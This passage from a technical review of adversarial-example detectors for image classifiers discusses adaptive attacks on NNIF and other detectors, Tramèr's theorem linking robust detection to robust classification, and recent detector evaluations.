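Two detectors that do comparatively well against DeepFool and EAD have also been tested against attackers who know the detector, in both cases by their own designers. Cohen and colleagues modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to keep the adversarial image's features close to those of the training images that were most helpful for the original image. They attacked 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the accuracy of detectors that used only the last hidden layer.

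| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.45% | 91.43% | 90.70% | 91.95% |
| Version aimed at NNIF | 90.99% | 89.74% | 92.29% | 90.81% |

NNIF lost about one percentage point under the attack, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that it is robust in a white-box setting. The evidence is weak because their attacker had the training data but not the detector's weights, and so knew less than the fully informed attackers of 2017. The attack also harmed DkNN about twice as much as NNIF, its intended target.

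More importantly, the attack's objective doesn't match what the detector measures. NNIF compares an image with the training images that support its current label, but the attack pulled the image towards those that supported its old label, which also makes the label harder to change. Even a perfect solution to this objective might not evade NNIF. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a substitute because they couldn't compute a gradient through the nearest-neighbour search. Matching the features of a clean image from another class, as in the 2020 review, would be a better test, because the adversarial image would then have much the same neighbours as that clean image.

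They also suggest using a single distance with a simple threshold, so that there are no trained detector weights to leak. The attacker would then have only one number to match.

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who could use the gradients of both the classifier and the detector. The detector's accuracy fell to 50.7%, which is no better than guessing if half the images were adversarial. Retraining raised its accuracy to 95.7%, but this is evidence of robustness only if it was measured with a new attack on the retrained detector. Hosseini's retrained detector failed that test.

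It is uncertain how either detector would do against outside attackers. NNIF is not among the 13 defences in the 2020 review or the 14 detectors whose claims Tramèr examined in 2021, and the 2023 detector came out after both studies.

### A robust detector would give a robust classifier

The failures so far are those of particular detectors, and a better detector might still succeed. Tramèr's theorem sets a general limit by linking detection to the older problem of classifying adversarial images correctly.

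Here, "detector" means the classifier and detector together. A detector is robust on a clean image *x* at distance ε if it accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of *x*. The theorem states that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, meaning that it correctly labels every image within ε/2 of *x*.

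Suppose an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2, to *x′*. The new classifier runs the detector on *x′* and returns the label of *x′* if the detector accepts it. If the detector rejects *x′*, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of *x′* until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

The search always finds an image, because *x* itself lies within ε/2 of *x′* and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds lies within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and accepted the image, so the label must be right. The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including L1, L2 and L-infinity.

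Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose someone sends each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can always detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. The code therefore detects twice as many errors as it can correct, just as a robust detector handles perturbations twice as large as the classifier built from it can.

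The classifier is far too slow to use. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number levels, so an exhaustive search would cover up to about 10^2931 images. But it needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a very robust detector would be as surprising as an equally accurate classifier that is robust at half the distance.

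Conversely, one can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. To fool this detector, an attacker would need an image *x′* within ε of *x* such that the classifier gives every image within ε/2 of *x′* the same wrong label. The midpoint between *x* and *x′* is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would have to mislabel it too, which contradicts its robustness. Unlike the first construction, this detector rejects every clean image on which the classifier isn't robust.

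### Checking published claims against the theorem

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the reported false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100% to estimate the share of images handled correctly. He then compared the result with the accuracy of the best robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier better than any known in 2021. The table shows six detectors discussed earlier, with L2 distances for pixel values between 0 and 1.

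| Detector | Dataset | Distance ε | Claimed for detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 (L-infinity) | at least 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L-infinity) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
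| Noise test | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L-infinity) | at least 66% | 79% |

The Mahalanobis claim implies a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255, which would still be a record today. The best hardened classifier in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaches 75.28% at the easier limit of 8/255.

Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as claims about every attack within the same distance. The theorem doesn't contradict a narrower claim to detect FGSM or DeepFool images made by an oblivious attacker. It sets no limit on how well a detector can do against DeepFool or EAD if the attack ignores the detector.

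Passing the check doesn't show that a detector is robust either. The noise test passes because its implied 66% is below the 79% that classifiers had already achieved, but two groups still defeated it. The check also requires a false positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so it doesn't work on results reported only as AUC, such as the AUC tables from the 2019 and 2023 comparisons.

A detector's reported results can be implausibly strong even when its designers test it with an attack that takes the detector into account. Against such an attack on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 4, one 2021 detector had a miss rate of at most 19% and a false positive rate of at most 20%. With a classifier error of 5%, these figures imply that a classifier could reach at least 56% accuracy under attack at distance 2, where the best classifier reached 10%. Tramèr concludes that stronger attacks could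 probably break the detector. On MNIST, the detector's paper allowed perturbations larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, match the theorem closely. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector handled 37% of images correctly at 8/255, and a certified classifier handled 39% at 4/255. At twice those distances, the detector handled 32% correctly and the classifier 33%.

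The theorem leaves open whether a fast version of the construction exists, though Tramèr thinks his approach is unlikely to yield one. It also doesn't cover attacks that place a visible patch on an image, because the usual measure of patch size isn't a proper distance. The theorem could also overstate the difficulty of detection if unlimited computing time makes robust classification much easier. In that case, a fast robust detector might exist even though no fast robust classifier does.

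### Informed attackers in recent work

Designers now often plan from the start for attackers who know the detector. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) trains its detector against an attacker that alters images to fool it, updating the detector's weights in response. This resembles the 25 rounds of retraining that failed in 2019, although the 2019 detector used only logits as input.

Papers on four image detectors from 2025 and 2026 test them against attackers who know the detector. Yun and colleagues, whose detector checks whether successive layers agree, use the orthogonal method from 2021. They count an attack as successful only if it fools the classifier and evades the detector. This success rate is more informative than AUC because it measures what the attacker wants. Like any detection rate, it means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

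*USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to the classifier and to a detector that compares a set of incoming images with a set of clean ones. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus the detection statistic, with equal weight on both, a fixed balance that the orthogonal method avoids. If one quantity is much larger than the other, the attack may mostly optimise the larger one and make the detector look more robust than it is.

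*GraphRectify*, which moves detectors from one network to another, also tests against attackers who take the detector into account, as do Vashagh and Razavi-Far, whose detector uses image-text models. *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends that such a test include a direct attack on each detector, a check that the perturbations stay within the stated limit, and the attack's success rate, so that readers can tell a strong detector from a weak attack. All four of these tests come from the detectors' own designers, as did most of the informed tests that the 2020 review overturned.
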